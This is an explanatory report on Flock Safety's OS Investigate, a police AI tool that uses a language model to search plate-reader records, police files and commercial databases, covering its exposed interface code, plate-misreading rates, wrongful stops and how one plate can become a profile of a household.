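# Flock Safety's OS Investigate: how a police AI tool finds vehicles without a plate and ranks drivers' associates

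## What OS Investigate is and how its code came to light

OS Investigate is Flock Safety's AI tool for police investigations. Flock is an American company best known for roadside cameras that read license plates. An officer types a request in ordinary English, and the tool searches camera records, police files and commercial databases for vehicles and people that match. Flock first called it Nightshift. In August 2026 a small group of police agencies was testing it, and by early December Flock still had not listed it among its products. Most of what outsiders know about how it works comes from an August article in the magazine WIRED, whose reporters had found code for much of the tool on Flock's own website.

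### Flock and its cameras

Gioino (2026), in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*, traces the company to a string of break-ins in metropolitan Atlanta, where Garrett Langley was working as an electrical engineer. Langley, now chief executive, and two former colleagues, Matt Feury and Paige Todd, built the first prototype at his kitchen table in three weeks. Their earliest customers were homeowners associations, which still accounted for more than 40% of the business four years later. Police contracts now make up a larger share. The company is nine years old, and investors valued it at $8.4 billion in April 2026, according to Primack (2026), in *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*. Besides plate readers, it sells video cameras, gunshot detectors, drones and software, and it told Gioino that more than half of its new revenue comes from these other products.

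Most people still use "Flock cameras" to mean the company's automated license plate readers (ALPRs), which are roadside cameras with software that photograph passing vehicles and record the plate, place and time. Cox (2026), in *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff*, reports that Flock's models also log color, make and other identifying features, and that police departments around the country both contribute to and search a national database of these records, typically without a warrant.

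Reports differ on the size of Flock's network. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* puts it at more than 6,000 communities, while Gioino, writing in the same month, reports more than 5,000 in 49 states. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports about 120,000 cameras.

Police usually use ALPRs with a hot list of plates they are already looking for, such as those of stolen cars. The software compares each plate a camera reads with the list and sends an alert when one matches. Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* contrasts this with OS Investigate, where an officer can run a pattern search, which starts with a place, a time period and a way of moving, and can find vehicles that were not on any list.

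A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to text. ChatGPT runs on one. The request a user types is called a prompt. A language model cannot search a police database on its own, so developers give it functions, which are defined operations, such as a plate search, that the model can call to get results. OS Investigate can access dispatch logs, which are running records of 911 calls and the officers sent to them.

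### From Night Shift to OS Investigate

Flock had advertised the tool for a year before WIRED wrote about it. On August 7, 2025, the company announced Flock Intelligence, a set of AI features for searching images and records in natural language. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) covered the launch the same day and quoted privacy advocates who called the update "abominable".

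Within days Langley had published a long blog post about it, *Amplified Intelligence* (Langley, 2025). Langley imagines a detective arriving in the morning to a file that an AI assistant has prepared overnight, with vehicles linked, related cases flagged and next steps suggested. One of the new tools, Night Shift, was to do this. In his example, an investigator already knows that suspects cross the Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland every night with stolen goods, and describes that pattern to Night Shift. The software looks for vehicles whose recorded movements match, runs further searches on them and returns a list of leads before the next shift begins. Officers could also give it a "be on the lookout" notice with only part of a plate.

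Langley put the AI in the middle of an investigation, after a case arrives and before someone decides what to do with it, and left both of those steps to people. The Bay Bridge search is still a fairly pure pattern search, because the officer has no plate or name, only a known crime and a pattern that somebody worked out beforehand.

Two months later, in October 2025, Langley demonstrated the tool in Denver at the annual conference of the International Association of Chiefs of Police. Perry's *Up close*, an article that Flock sponsored on the trade site Police1, gives the fullest description of the demonstration. The name was by then a single word, NightShift, and Langley explained it as a "third shift", a crime analyst who never goes home. The tool drew its data through Flock Nova, the company's platform for joining camera records with police and other records. Using armored-truck robberies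 as his example, Langley said that in less than a minute he could search all of a city's cameras, pick out the cars that had been following the trucks, look up earlier arrests in the police records system and alert a colleague. He also showed the tool building hot lists automatically.

Langley also said that no officer can testify that the AI named a suspect, so Flock had built NightShift to let a person retrace every step it took, which he called "breadcrumb transparency". The article was sponsored, so it is a decent record of what Flock wanted police chiefs to hear but weak evidence that the tool did any of this reliably.

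In January 2026, agencies could apply through a short web form, Flock Safety's *Flock Amplified Intelligence Early Access*. By August 10, 2026, before WIRED's article, the company had put up a waitlist page, *Meet the AI platform built to move public safety faster*, under its FlockOS software brand. The page offered police agencies "Limited Early Access", supported by "independent research partners and legal review". It does not mention OS Investigate. The timing and the "OS" in the new name suggest that the page refers to the same testing program, but this is a guess.

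### What the login pages gave away

According to The Next Web, WIRED reporters Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron worked from files exposed through Flock's own login pages. Part of a web application runs on the company's servers, where visitors can't see it. The rest is a bundle of files that the server sends to the visitor's browser, which needs them to draw the screens, including labels, menus, blank forms and sample requests. Developers often pack the screens for logged-in users into the same bundle as the login page, so anyone who opens the login page receives those screens too, even without a password.

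The reporters used the files to build a mock-up of the interface, with help from Buchodi, a pseudonymous independent security and privacy researcher. Gizmodo states that they did this without direct access to the tool. They could see what an officer would see before pressing "submit", but they never ran a search.

The code still revealed the prompts, the search forms and the intended order of steps, according to The Next Web. Gizmodo counts 69 prewritten prompts, which an officer can edit and submit. One looks for witnesses to an unspecified event by finding the vehicles that cameras have recorded most often in a chosen neighborhood, at a chosen time of day, over the past 14 days. The code also listed 45 functions, according to *This Flock AI Tool Finds You Without A Name Or Plate* (Kresak, 2026), and provided for ranking a driver's "associates" by how often their vehicles turn up at the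 same camera. Interface code can also hint at what the server is expected to return, since the screen needs a place to display it. A field for phone numbers, for example, would indicate that the tool was meant to receive them.

The rest of the application stayed on Flock's servers. According to The Next Web, the code did not show the reporters the model's underlying instructions or the checks that the servers apply. A developer places such instructions ahead of every user's request, and they can direct a model to refuse some requests or word its results cautiously. If Flock had instructed the model to refuse any search around a place of worship, the mock-up would look the same.

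Server checks raise a similar difficulty for some of the most widely repeated claims in August. Gizmodo reports that the tool asks officers for a reason for each search but does not appear to require that the reason have any particular length or detail. That finding is solid for the form, but the server might still reject a one-letter reason. Chad Marlow, an attorney at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told WIRED that there did not seem to be "any limitations on the prompts", a remark that Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* reproduces. He was right to say "seem", because limits on what a model will answer are usually set on the server, which nobody outside Flock has examined.

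The code can also make the tool look more capable than it is. A function may be unfinished, switched off, or dependent on a database that a given department has never connected. Interface code also cannot show how many officers have used the tool, on whom, or how often its leads were right.

Within those limits, the evidence is good. It is Flock's own code rather than a secondhand account, and it agrees with what Langley had shown in public. His armored-truck example goes from a camera search to a search for cars travelling with a target to a check of arrest records. WIRED reported all three capabilities ten months later.

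### What was new in August 2026

Several of the abilities that made headlines were older than WIRED's article. In February 2025, Flock Safety (2025) announced alerts for suspect vehicles that its cameras had picked up in more than one state over 30 days. The ACLU of South Dakota has quoted the company's marketing for a "Convoy Search", which finds vehicles that often appear together, and for another search that finds vehicles seen at multiple locations. These belong to an existing product with a confusingly similar name, Investigations Manager. Natural-language search was public from the launch of Flock Intelligence, and OS Investigate itself became public the same week under its first name.

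Until August 2026, the public had Langley's anecdotes but few details about OS Investigate. After that, anyone could read the wording of prewritten prompts, see which blanks an officer fills in, and count the functions and the kinds of record that one typed request might reach.

The wording mattered more than the counts. Langley's best-known examples, stolen goods on a bridge and robbed armored trucks, begin with a crime, whereas the witness prompt begins with a neighborhood. Engadget points out that an officer can use it without entering any incident. The 2025 presentations did not rule out such a search, but a police chief or city council member who had followed them all could reasonably have believed that officers would use the tool only once a case was open.

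### The denial and the reply

For years Flock has told the public that its cameras "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals", according to The Next Web. Flock's website makes a narrower claim, quoted by Gizmodo, that the plate readers do "not identify people by their faces" or "identify who is inside a vehicle". Gioino reports that Langley made a similar case to a Los Angeles television station in 2026. He called the process "pretty simple" and said that the company takes a picture of a passing car and reads its plate.

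The claim about identification is fair for a single camera, since a photograph of the back of a car doesn't show a name. The claim about tracking is weaker even without AI because, as Cox observes, a series of timestamped sightings of a car is by extension a record of a person's movements. According to The Next Web, OS Investigate can also identify people by attaching names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts to a plate.

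Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel told WIRED that OS Investigate was in development with a small group of law-enforcement partners, was separate from the license-plate product, and might change in its capabilities before any wider release. According to the summary Gizmodo quotes, the tool is meant to help investigators "work across information their agencies already have access to".

If the products are separate, the old sentence about cameras can stand, because separate software identifies people later. But that distinction will not reassure a driver much, because OS Investigate searches the camera records, among other things, and can identify people even though the plate readers cannot. Noel Pichardo, a former police officer who reviewed the software and its prompts for WIRED, told the magazine he did not know how anyone could argue against the idea that Flock "literally tracks people".

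Flock did not dispute the features that WIRED described, though that does not confirm each of them. Lewbel's caution about future changes also lets Flock drop any of the 69 prompts without contradicting itself. But Flock knows which functions work, and if the reporters had mistaken abandoned code for a live feature, the obvious reply would have been to say so.

### Where the tool is and is not in use

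Some accounts overstate how widely OS Investigate has been deployed. Engadget correctly reports that the tool draws on a network of cameras in 6,000 communities. *Flock Safety's AI Surveillance Tool Enables Widespread Driver Tracking and Rights Violations*, an entry in an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, instead describes the tool itself as "Deployed across 6,000 US communities". The entry is marked as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Kresak's opening makes a milder form of the error by saying that police "can now" track a vehicle by its movements alone. According to Flock, at most a handful of test agencies could do this.

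The OECD entry also attributes stalking by officers to the tool. But the stalking cases that The Next Web describes, citing the *Washington Post*, involve plate-reading technology already in use. The entry therefore presents a risk that critics foresee in OS Investigate as a harm that has already happened.

The number of agencies testing OS Investigate does not determine how many drivers it can reach. Police with ordinary Flock access can already search records that other departments contribute. If OS Investigate can search those records too, a test agency in one state could receive results about drivers in another, even if police there have never heard of the tool.

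A second WIRED investigation, from September 2026, also draws on code that Flock delivers to a browser, but it covers the search interface that officers already use. TechRadar describes tools for finding vehicles by type, color and feature, and a free-form query that can search for almost anything in view of a full video camera, but not of a plate reader. It also describes an "AI-powered watch list" that lets police monitor part of a city continuously until a person who fits a description appears. The interface blocks some search terms, including ones related to race, ethnicity and religion. Flock calls the free-form feature FreeForm. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of real searches for people, including "person on skateboard".

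According to Engadget, OS Investigate can also search an area drawn on a map for someone who matches a physical description. But the skateboard search is evidence about FreeForm and about how officers behave when they have such a feature. The blocked terms also belong to the existing interface, and it is not known whether OS Investigate has the same blocks.

Cities cancelled contracts with Flock over its cameras during the autumn that followed. On December 2, 2026, the company announced layoffs. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reports, from a notice to Georgia labor officials, that Flock is cutting 391 of its 1,409 jobs. The company plans to run its drone business as an independent brand and promised a new product within weeks to counter misuse of its plate readers, but didn't specify how it would work. Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our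 Team* describes the company as refocusing on "drones, responsible LPR and community safety" (LPR stands for license plate readers). On December 3, the product menu on the same site listed FlockOS, FreeForm and Investigations Manager, but neither OS Investigate nor Nightshift. The absence of both names is consistent with the tool still being in testing, but also with Flock having shelved it or renamed it again.

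## How a passing car becomes a searchable record

OS Investigate uses records that cameras have already made. If a camera misreads a plate, the wrong number is still in the database when an officer searches it days later.

### From photograph to record

A plate reader on a pole photographs a passing car. The City of Oakland (2023) describes its plate readers as a regular color camera paired with an infrared one for use in the dark. Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025) states that the device holds the pictures briefly and then uploads them to Amazon's cloud servers. Software on those servers then reads the plate using optical character recognition (OCR) and identifies features of the vehicle such as its color and make, according to a Flock Safety brochure. The server stores the results so that officers can search them.

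The record below is an illustration, with all values invented. Its fields follow the list in Flock's policy, except for the confidence score. Langley (2026) writes in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that every read has a confidence score. A sample record in *VSP Events*, from Eagle Eye Networks, another maker of camera software, shows the score as a decimal.

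| Field | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Vehicle image | Photograph of the rear of the car |
| Plate image | Close-up cropped from the photograph |
| Plate number | XMP1289 |
| Plate state | Georgia |
| Reading confidence | 0.97 |
| Vehicle characteristics | Blue Toyota SUV, roof rack, bumper sticker |
| Date and time | November 18, 2026, 5:42 p.m. |
| Camera location | Main Street at First Avenue, northbound |

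The photograph can show details that the record's fields don't include, such as the driver's face. Roseville, California, aimed its cameras only at the backs of cars to avoid recording drivers' faces, TechSpot reports.

### Finding a car without its plate

If mud covers the plate, the car still leaves a record with a picture, a description, a time and a place. Officers can search for it by description, a feature that Flock markets as Vehicle Signature or Vehicle Fingerprint. A Flock Safety brochure lists filters for make, body type, color, state of registration, decals, bumper stickers and racks. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* adds damage and aftermarket wheels. An officer might search for every silver pickup with a roof rack that passed two cameras near a burglary between 1 and 3 a.m. and look through the photographs. Officers can also search by partial or temporary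 plate number, according to Flock Safety's *Flock LPR*.

A description can fit many cars, and the software sometimes describes a car incorrectly. Flock cites evaluations in which its cameras correctly classified 92% of vehicles by type, according to APH Networks' *Flock's AI Cameras May Have Misread Over 70% of License Plates*. At that rate, the software files about one vehicle in twelve under the wrong type.

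Even a correct description can lead police to the wrong person. In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking and had no plate number. Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) recounts that Flock returned a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail. The institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, so it is not neutral, but it is clear enough that the officers treated a resemblance as an identification.

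### FreeForm and searches for people

FreeForm replaces the filters with a text box, where an officer can type "dark SUV with rear bumper damage". In a testimonial that Flock published, an operator at the Elk Grove, California, police department says a search that used to mean looking through 6,000 hits can now bring up three cars. The operator doesn't say how often the right car is among the three.

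According to Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*, searching for a description of a person returns results only from video feeds, while searching for a description of a vehicle returns results from both video and plate readers. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* identifies the video cameras as Flock's Condor line.

Besides the skateboarder, 404 Media found searches such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some named the target's race or mentioned signs of political affiliation, and some covered many hundreds of cameras. Jalopnik quotes others from the same data, including "male with tattoos" and one that begins "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair".

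That last search seems to conflict with the blocks on race, ethnicity and religion that WIRED reported in September 2026. Flock may have added the blocks after officers ran the searches, or the filter may miss some wordings.

Search logs from Dunwoody, Georgia, show some of what an earlier version of the filter blocked and allowed. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, on an activist website, reproduces prompts that an account called "Flock Intelligence" entered between August and December 2025. The software blocked "four people inside car" and "crazy looking car". It allowed "person on scooter", and it showed a warning for "vehicle with trump bumper sticker" but then ran the search. So a filter that stops searches by race may still allow searches by political opinion when a bumper sticker shows it.

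The watch list applies a description, such as "person wearing scrubs", to new video instead of stored footage. According to TechRadar, the interface warns officers that AI can make mistakes but gives them no real way to judge how inaccurate a result might be. Officers can rate the results, and the software uses the ratings to refine its results.

| Search | Camera it needs |
|---|---|
| Full, partial or temporary plate | Plate reader |
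| Vehicle description from filters | Plate reader |
| FreeForm description of a vehicle | Plate reader or video camera |
| FreeForm description of a person | Video camera |
| Watch list for a person | Video camera |

Flock Safety's *What Do Flock Cameras Actually Capture?* (2026) states that the company's cameras are not designed to search for people. That is therefore true of the plate readers but not of everything the company sells. Many towns have both plate readers and video cameras. The police in Addison, Texas, use 65 plate readers and 20 Flock video cameras, according to Addison Police Department's *Flock Safety FAQs*. A department with no video cameras of its own may still be able to search for people, because FreeForm can also search footage that other agencies, campuses and businesses share.

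### What the confidence score means

A confidence score is the software's estimate of how likely it is to have read the plate correctly. Verkada, another camera maker, defines it this way for its customers. No one has checked the plate at this point, and a reading with a high score can still be wrong. The score is useful only if it matches actual accuracy, so that about 90 of every 100 readings scored 0.90 are correct. Flock Safety lists its models' error rates in low light, at difficult angles and with blur among the data it keeps. Outsiders could learn more from those rates than from a single overall figure.

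In *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, the car journalist Joel Feder got Langley to explain how Flock uses the score, with the plate FEDER as the example. If the software is 99% confident of the first four letters but only 80% confident of the R, Flock does not send an alert. Langley declined to tell Feder the threshold.

Langley also said that Flock saves the image from such a doubtful read, so the cutoff he described protects drivers from false alerts in patrol cars but does not keep doubtful reads out of the database. Any search of stored records needs its own cutoff, and raising it will exclude more wrong matches but also miss more real sightings.

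### How often plate readers are wrong

Flock has at various times claimed accuracy of 93% to 99%, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. These figures may not all measure the same thing. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a post by the public relations firm Red Banyan, lists three rates that Flock publishes: better than 98% for capturing a plate, better than 96% for OCR and better than 97% for identifying the state. Red Banyan takes the OCR rate to be per character. If so, and if errors are independent, the chance of getting all seven characters of a plate right is 0.96 to the seventh power, or about 75%. If the rate is per plate, the chance is 96%.

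Other plate-reading systems have scored in the mid-90s or better, in percentage terms, but these tests didn't measure Flock's cameras on American roads. BGR's *How Often Are Toll Cameras Wrong?* reports that a study for the Washington State Transportation Commission found accuracy above 95% in real-world use as of 2024. In January 2026 results compiled in Wizwand's *License Plate Recognition on AOLP (test)*, two commercial readers got 95.5% and 97.1% right on AOLP, a public set of photographs of Taiwanese plates, and the best research systems got 99.4%.

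Police in Roseville reviewed 1,427 alerts from Flock's cameras from 2023 and 2024 and found that 71% came from misread plates, Carscoops (2026) reports, citing records that Business Insider obtained. The cameras read a 9 on one man's plate as an 8 at least six times. The cameras also failed to send alerts for some vehicles that police were looking for. Flock blamed an unusual setup of older cameras, which Roseville had mounted higher and farther from the road than the company recommends and pointed only at the backs of cars. Internal emails show that Flock's engineers worked on the recurring errors. None of the misreads led to a traffic stop, because Roseville requires officers to verify every alert.

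The 71% is a share of alerts, and the cameras probably misread a far smaller share of all plates. Suppose 10,000 cars pass a camera each day and it misreads 2% of their plates, or 200. Suppose also that one of the 10,000 cars is on the hot list, and that one misreading in 200 happens to match a number on it. The camera will then send about one correct alert and one false alert a day, so about half its alerts will be wrong even though it reads 98% of plates correctly. When wanted cars are rare, even a low misreading rate can make a large share of alerts false.

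In August 2026 Langley wrote that Flock's safeguards result in fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts, though he had told Feder in July that the rate was less than one in a million. Roseville found about a thousand errors in 1,427 alerts. Roseville's setup may explain part of the gap, but Langley's figure also includes only the errors people report. If an officer looks at the photograph, sees the mistake and drives on, the error may never be counted.

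### Two wrongful stops

In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, read a 7 as a 2. According to the Institute for Justice, officers detained the innocent driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. Either the software assigned high confidence to the wrong digit or Flock's filter was too loose to stop the alert. The human check also failed, since comparing the plate with the alert should have revealed the difference. CBS News describes the opposite error in Española, New Mexico, where a camera read a 2 as a 7 and police handcuffed a 12-year-old.

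A different error led to Feder's own stop in Plymouth, Minnesota, in June 2026. He was test-driving a Range Rover with the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM, on which the 10 is much smaller than the other characters. Feder explains in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates* that somebody had misplaced a similar plate, 34 03 DTM, at a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The company reported it lost, and it went into the national police database as 34DTM, without the small digits.

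Flock's cameras found 34DTM on Feder's car and alerted the police. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Flock spokesman as saying that the software had worked as intended. He said it would have sent the alert even if the 10 had been full size, because police sometimes have only part of a plate and want to see partial matches. Flock trains officers to compare the full plate themselves.

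Officer Ganshyn (2026) writes in *Supplemental Report* that he ran "NJ 34DTM" through the national database and learned that it was a lost manufacturer's plate. But he had looked up the shortened number, so the database returned the same faulty entry that had set off the alert. The photograph on the officers' phones showed the 10 missing from that number. Four police cars then boxed Feder in outside a department store. Ganshyn told Feder that cameras were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week.

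Better character recognition would not have prevented this, and it cannot help when the list is out of date. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers two months of alerts from cameras inside Los Angeles police cars. Officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate matches and then learned that the vehicles were not stolen. Alerts also led them to 337 stolen vehicles. The cameras came from Axon, although some press accounts attributed the 161 alerts to Flock. In the cases that the Institute for Justice collected, machines misreading plates caused only about a third of the mistakes.

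### Wrong records in later searches

A camera that misread 2% of 10,000 cars a day would add 200 wrong records daily. Flock now keeps records for seven days by default, so about 1,400 wrong records would be in the database at any time. Nearly all would have set off no alert, giving officers no reason to look at them.

When a camera misreads a plate, a later search for the correct number misses that sighting. If the wrong number belongs to another vehicle, the record also places that vehicle somewhere it wasn't. A car that passes five cameras, each with a 98% chance of reading its plate correctly, has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of being misread at least once.

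Langley told Feder that the rate of false alerts is the one to worry about, not the rate of all misreads. That is reasonable for hot lists, where a misread does little harm unless it matches a wanted plate, but less so for a pattern search, which can use any stored record, including those of cars that nobody was looking for.

Many pattern searches are partly protected from random misreadings because they look for a vehicle that appears repeatedly, and a random error is unlikely to produce the same wrong plate number twice. But the cameras made the same substitution in the Roseville driver's plate at least six times, and a search for repeat visitors would have treated those records as repeated sightings of somebody else's car.

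## How the AI model combines police and commercial records

A camera record contains a plate number, a place and a time, but no name. To identify a person from the record, someone has to look up the plate in a second database, use the result to search a third, and so on. Detectives have long done this by hand. In OS Investigate, a language model selects which database to search next and then writes up the results.

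### The working loop

When an officer submits a request, the software sends it to the model with a list of functions. The list gives each function's name, its purpose and the details it needs, such as a plate number and a range of dates. The model can then write either an answer for the officer or a function call, a short piece of text that names one function and fills in those details.

Ordinary software reads the call, runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model works from. The model then either makes another call or writes an answer, which ends the loop. Developers commonly connect language models to databases this way. The functions that WIRED found fit this design, although the reporters could not see the software that runs the searches.

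Some requests need only one call. Perry gives "Show me residential burglaries in the last seven days" as an example from the Denver demonstration, and a single search of police records would answer it. Langley's armored-truck search needs several. The model would have to find where cameras recorded the trucks, search for other vehicles that passed the same cameras soon afterwards, pick out the plates that appear repeatedly, and check for earlier arrests. Arrest records are about people, so unless a police file already lists the plate, the tool must find out whose car it is before it can check for arrests, a step Langley's description omits.

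Each call depends on the results of earlier ones. If the model looks up the wrong owner, every later search can return accurate records about the wrong person. The model also works only from what the functions return. If a search finds 900 vehicles and the software passes only the first 100 to the model, the answer will be based on those 100, and the officer may not know there were more.

The loop also sends police records through the model. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, told Kresak that officers want to use AI on internal records but cannot let the data leave the premises. He expects many organizations to run models on their own machines. Neither Kresak nor The Next Web reports which model OS Investigate uses or where it runs.

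### What the 45 functions can reach

The first five kinds of data in the table come from Kresak's account of the 45 functions, and the last two come from The Next Web. Neither source names individual functions or gives the number of functions for each kind of data. The other columns describe what such records usually contain and where they usually come from.

| Kind of data | What it holds | Who supplies it | What joining it adds |
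|---|---|---|---|
| Plate scans | Plate, vehicle description, place and time | Flock cameras, including those that other agencies share | Where a vehicle has been |
| Camera metadata | Details of the camera, such as its location and direction | Flock | Which sightings fall within an area or along a route |
| Arrest records | Name, date, alleged offense, often a home address | Police departments and jails | Whether police have arrested a person before |
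| Case files | Reports on suspects, victims, witnesses and vehicles | Police departments | Links between a plate or name and earlier investigations |
| 911 dispatch logs | Time, place and type of call, and the officers sent | Dispatch centers | A time and place around which to search the cameras |
| Ballistics results | Comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases | Police and forensic laboratories | Links between shootings that involved the same gun |
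| Commercial identity databases | Names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers, online accounts | Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information | The person and household behind a plate |

Combining records can help detectives connect separate shootings. Suppose a laboratory finds that the same gun was used in two shootings on opposite sides of a city. Dispatch logs give the time and place of each, so a detective can search camera records for vehicles that were near both. Without the laboratory's result, the detective would have had little reason to compare the two places. But the result has to arrive before the seven-day retention period ends.

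In Flock's own example, from Baldwin County, Georgia, Langley writes that Nova's AI features helped the sheriff's office link a gas station theft to five older unsolved cases, and that detectives then had to confirm the leads. The example shows that the tool can find a real link, but Langley doesn't say how many other cases the software suggested, so readers can't tell how often its links are real.

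Case files need more careful reading than arrest records because they name many people who are not suspects. ACLU's *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026) points out that police frequently investigate people they never arrest or charge, and in the process store sensitive information about those people's families, neighbors and coworkers. A driver whose name appears in three case files may be a burglar or the victim of three burglaries, and the model has to infer which from the text of the reports.

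Commercial identity databases cover the widest range of people, including those who have never had any contact with the police. S.T.O.P. (2026), a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, objected that the tool could build profiles of people who have not been charged with a crime. Those people could include witnesses. Engadget describes a search that starts with vehicles near a crime and ends with a possible witness's name, home address, relatives and friends.

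### Flock Nova and the breached data

The tool that Langley demonstrated in Denver drew its data through Flock Nova, so Nova's history is the best available guide to where OS Investigate gets its records. Flock Safety announced Nova in February 2025 as a way to search camera records, dispatch systems and police case records together. It also offered agencies an agreement that let them share dispatch and case records with each other, so a detective in one town could find a report that an officer wrote in another.

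Three months later, 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* described leaked slides, staff messages and a recording of an internal meeting. In the meeting, a Flock employee said Nova would let police "jump from LPR to person" and then find others connected to that person by marriage or gang affiliation. One message mentioned 20 data sources, each of which an agency could switch on or off.

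The employee said some of the personal information would come from data breaches, such as the 2021 breach of ParkMobile, a parking app. The stolen data listed plate numbers with their owners' email addresses, phone numbers and sometimes mailing addresses, so it could connect a plate to a person without a vehicle registration. The employee also named the credit bureaus Equifax and TransUnion as sources. TransUnion sells TLOxp, a product that can include addresses, social media data and vehicle ownership. Marriage licenses, property records and campaign finance records would supply the rest. TransUnion declined to discuss individual business relationships, and Equifax did not respond to 404 Media.

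Some Flock employees objected. One wrote that they were "pretty horrified to hear we use stolen data in our system" and asked whether data stolen from Flock should then become standard in everyone else's products.

Flock Safety's *Correcting the Record* (2025) states that Nova will supply public records, plate-reader data and open-source intelligence, which is information gathered from publicly available sources. Agencies can connect their own case, dispatch and jail records, and those of other agencies that agree to share. On May 30, 2025, Flock announced that it would not supply breached data. According to 404 Media's *Flock Decides Not to Use Hacked Data in People Search Tool*, an executive told staff the same day that investigators had asked for breached data to help solve crimes such as child sexual abuse and human trafficking. The executive said Flock had explored the idea and rejected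 it after a policy review.

It is unclear how far the plan had gone. In its post, Flock blamed the leak story on rumors and early product discussions, but the employee on the recording had used the present tense: "Nova ingests that". A few agencies had been testing Nova for about three months by then, and Flock didn't say in the post whether any of them could search the ParkMobile data.

The promise also covers only data that Flock supplies. In the post, Flock acknowledges that some agencies were already using breached data from elsewhere, but does not say whether they may connect it to Nova. Flock also did not announce that it was dropping the credit bureaus. Its list of sources does not mention them, but WIRED found commercial identity databases among OS Investigate's sources a year later. Flock may count such databases as public records, or agencies may connect their own subscriptions.

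San Diego police signed up for a free one-year Nova pilot in December 2025, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which obtained the contract. After the pilot, the service would have cost $230,000 a year. The department did not put the contract through the city's review of new surveillance technology, arguing that Nova was exempt because it analyzes data from technology the city had already approved. Police told Axios in April 2026 that they had never activated Nova and no longer planned to, because they were short of resources.

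San Diego's argument resembles Flock's description of OS Investigate as a way to work across information that agencies already have. Both rest on the assumption that joining records adds nothing important. That assumption is fair for a single lookup, since a detective could already find a car's owner and search for that person elsewhere. The employee on the leaked recording likewise said that police use these tools every day but in a "fragmented" way.

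When police had to combine these records by hand, the effort limited how many people they looked up. A detective who needs an hour to research one driver will do it for a suspect, but probably not for all fifty drivers who passed a crime scene. Langley says the tool does in a minute what takes an analyst days. At that speed, the detective can research all fifty, most of whom will have had nothing to do with the crime. Flock's best reply is that one platform can log searches that officers used to run across many systems, which would make misuse easier to find.

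### From one plate to a household

The invented Toyota from the earlier sample record, with the Georgia plate XMP1289, shows how the tool combines records. The Next Web reports what the tool can attach to a plate but not the order of the searches, so the order below follows 404 Media's description of how police do this by hand.

1. **Plate to owner.** The plate number and state lead to a vehicle registration, which gives the owner's name and address. Police usually get this from a state motor vehicle department, though a commercial database may also have it.
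2. **Owner to identity record.** A search for the name and address in a commercial database returns phone numbers, earlier addresses and perhaps a date of birth.
3. **Identity record to relatives.** Marriage licenses and shared addresses suggest a spouse, parents or adult children.
4. **Phone number to accounts.** A phone number or email address can lead to online accounts that somebody registered with it.
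5. **Name to police records.** The name and date of birth lead to arrests and case files, for the owner and possibly for the relatives too.

The result is a workup, a compiled profile of a person. An officer who supplies one plate number may get information about five or six people, most of whom never drove past the camera.

Nova can also search in the other direction, from a name to a vehicle. Flock Safety's *One Platform One Picture One Clear Mission* tells officers to type a name, phone number or plate to see what is connected to it. In an example from Flock Safety's *Why Public Safety Needs a New Kind of Platform* (2025), a detective investigating burglaries in three towns gets a partial name at 7:12 a.m. By 7:17 she has connected it to a vehicle, an address and three open cases. She could then use the vehicle's plate to search camera records for where the car had been. The example does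 not give the number of other people who matched the partial name.

### Three workups from a list of arrests

One of the prewritten prompts starts with people instead of a vehicle. According to The Next Web, it tells the AI model to find everyone police have arrested more than twice in two years, map their homes and prepare a detailed workup on three of them.

The model would first need a function that searches arrest records. The software would have to count each person's arrests and keep everyone with at least three. It would then map a home address for each person. For three of the people, the model would search the other databases, much as it did for the owner of the Toyota, and write up the results.

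To count a person's arrests, the software has to know which records belong to the same person. Suppose police have arrested two men named James Carter twice each. If the software treats them as one man, it counts four arrests and puts him on the list, although neither man should be there. If one man's four arrests are split evenly between two spellings of his name, the software may treat him as two men with two arrests each and leave him off.

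The Next Web does not report how the tool chooses the three people. It might take those with the most arrests or the most recent arrests, take the first three in the list, or leave the choice to the model. If 200 people qualify, the selection method matters more than the arrest count because it decides which three get a workup.

A detective with a series of unsolved burglaries might sensibly check whether anyone with several recent burglary arrests lives nearby. But the prompt, as The Next Web describes it, does not mention an open case or a type of offense, so three arrests for trespassing would count as much as three for robbery. A man who sleeps in a shelter might qualify through trespassing arrests, and the map could then show the shelter as his home.

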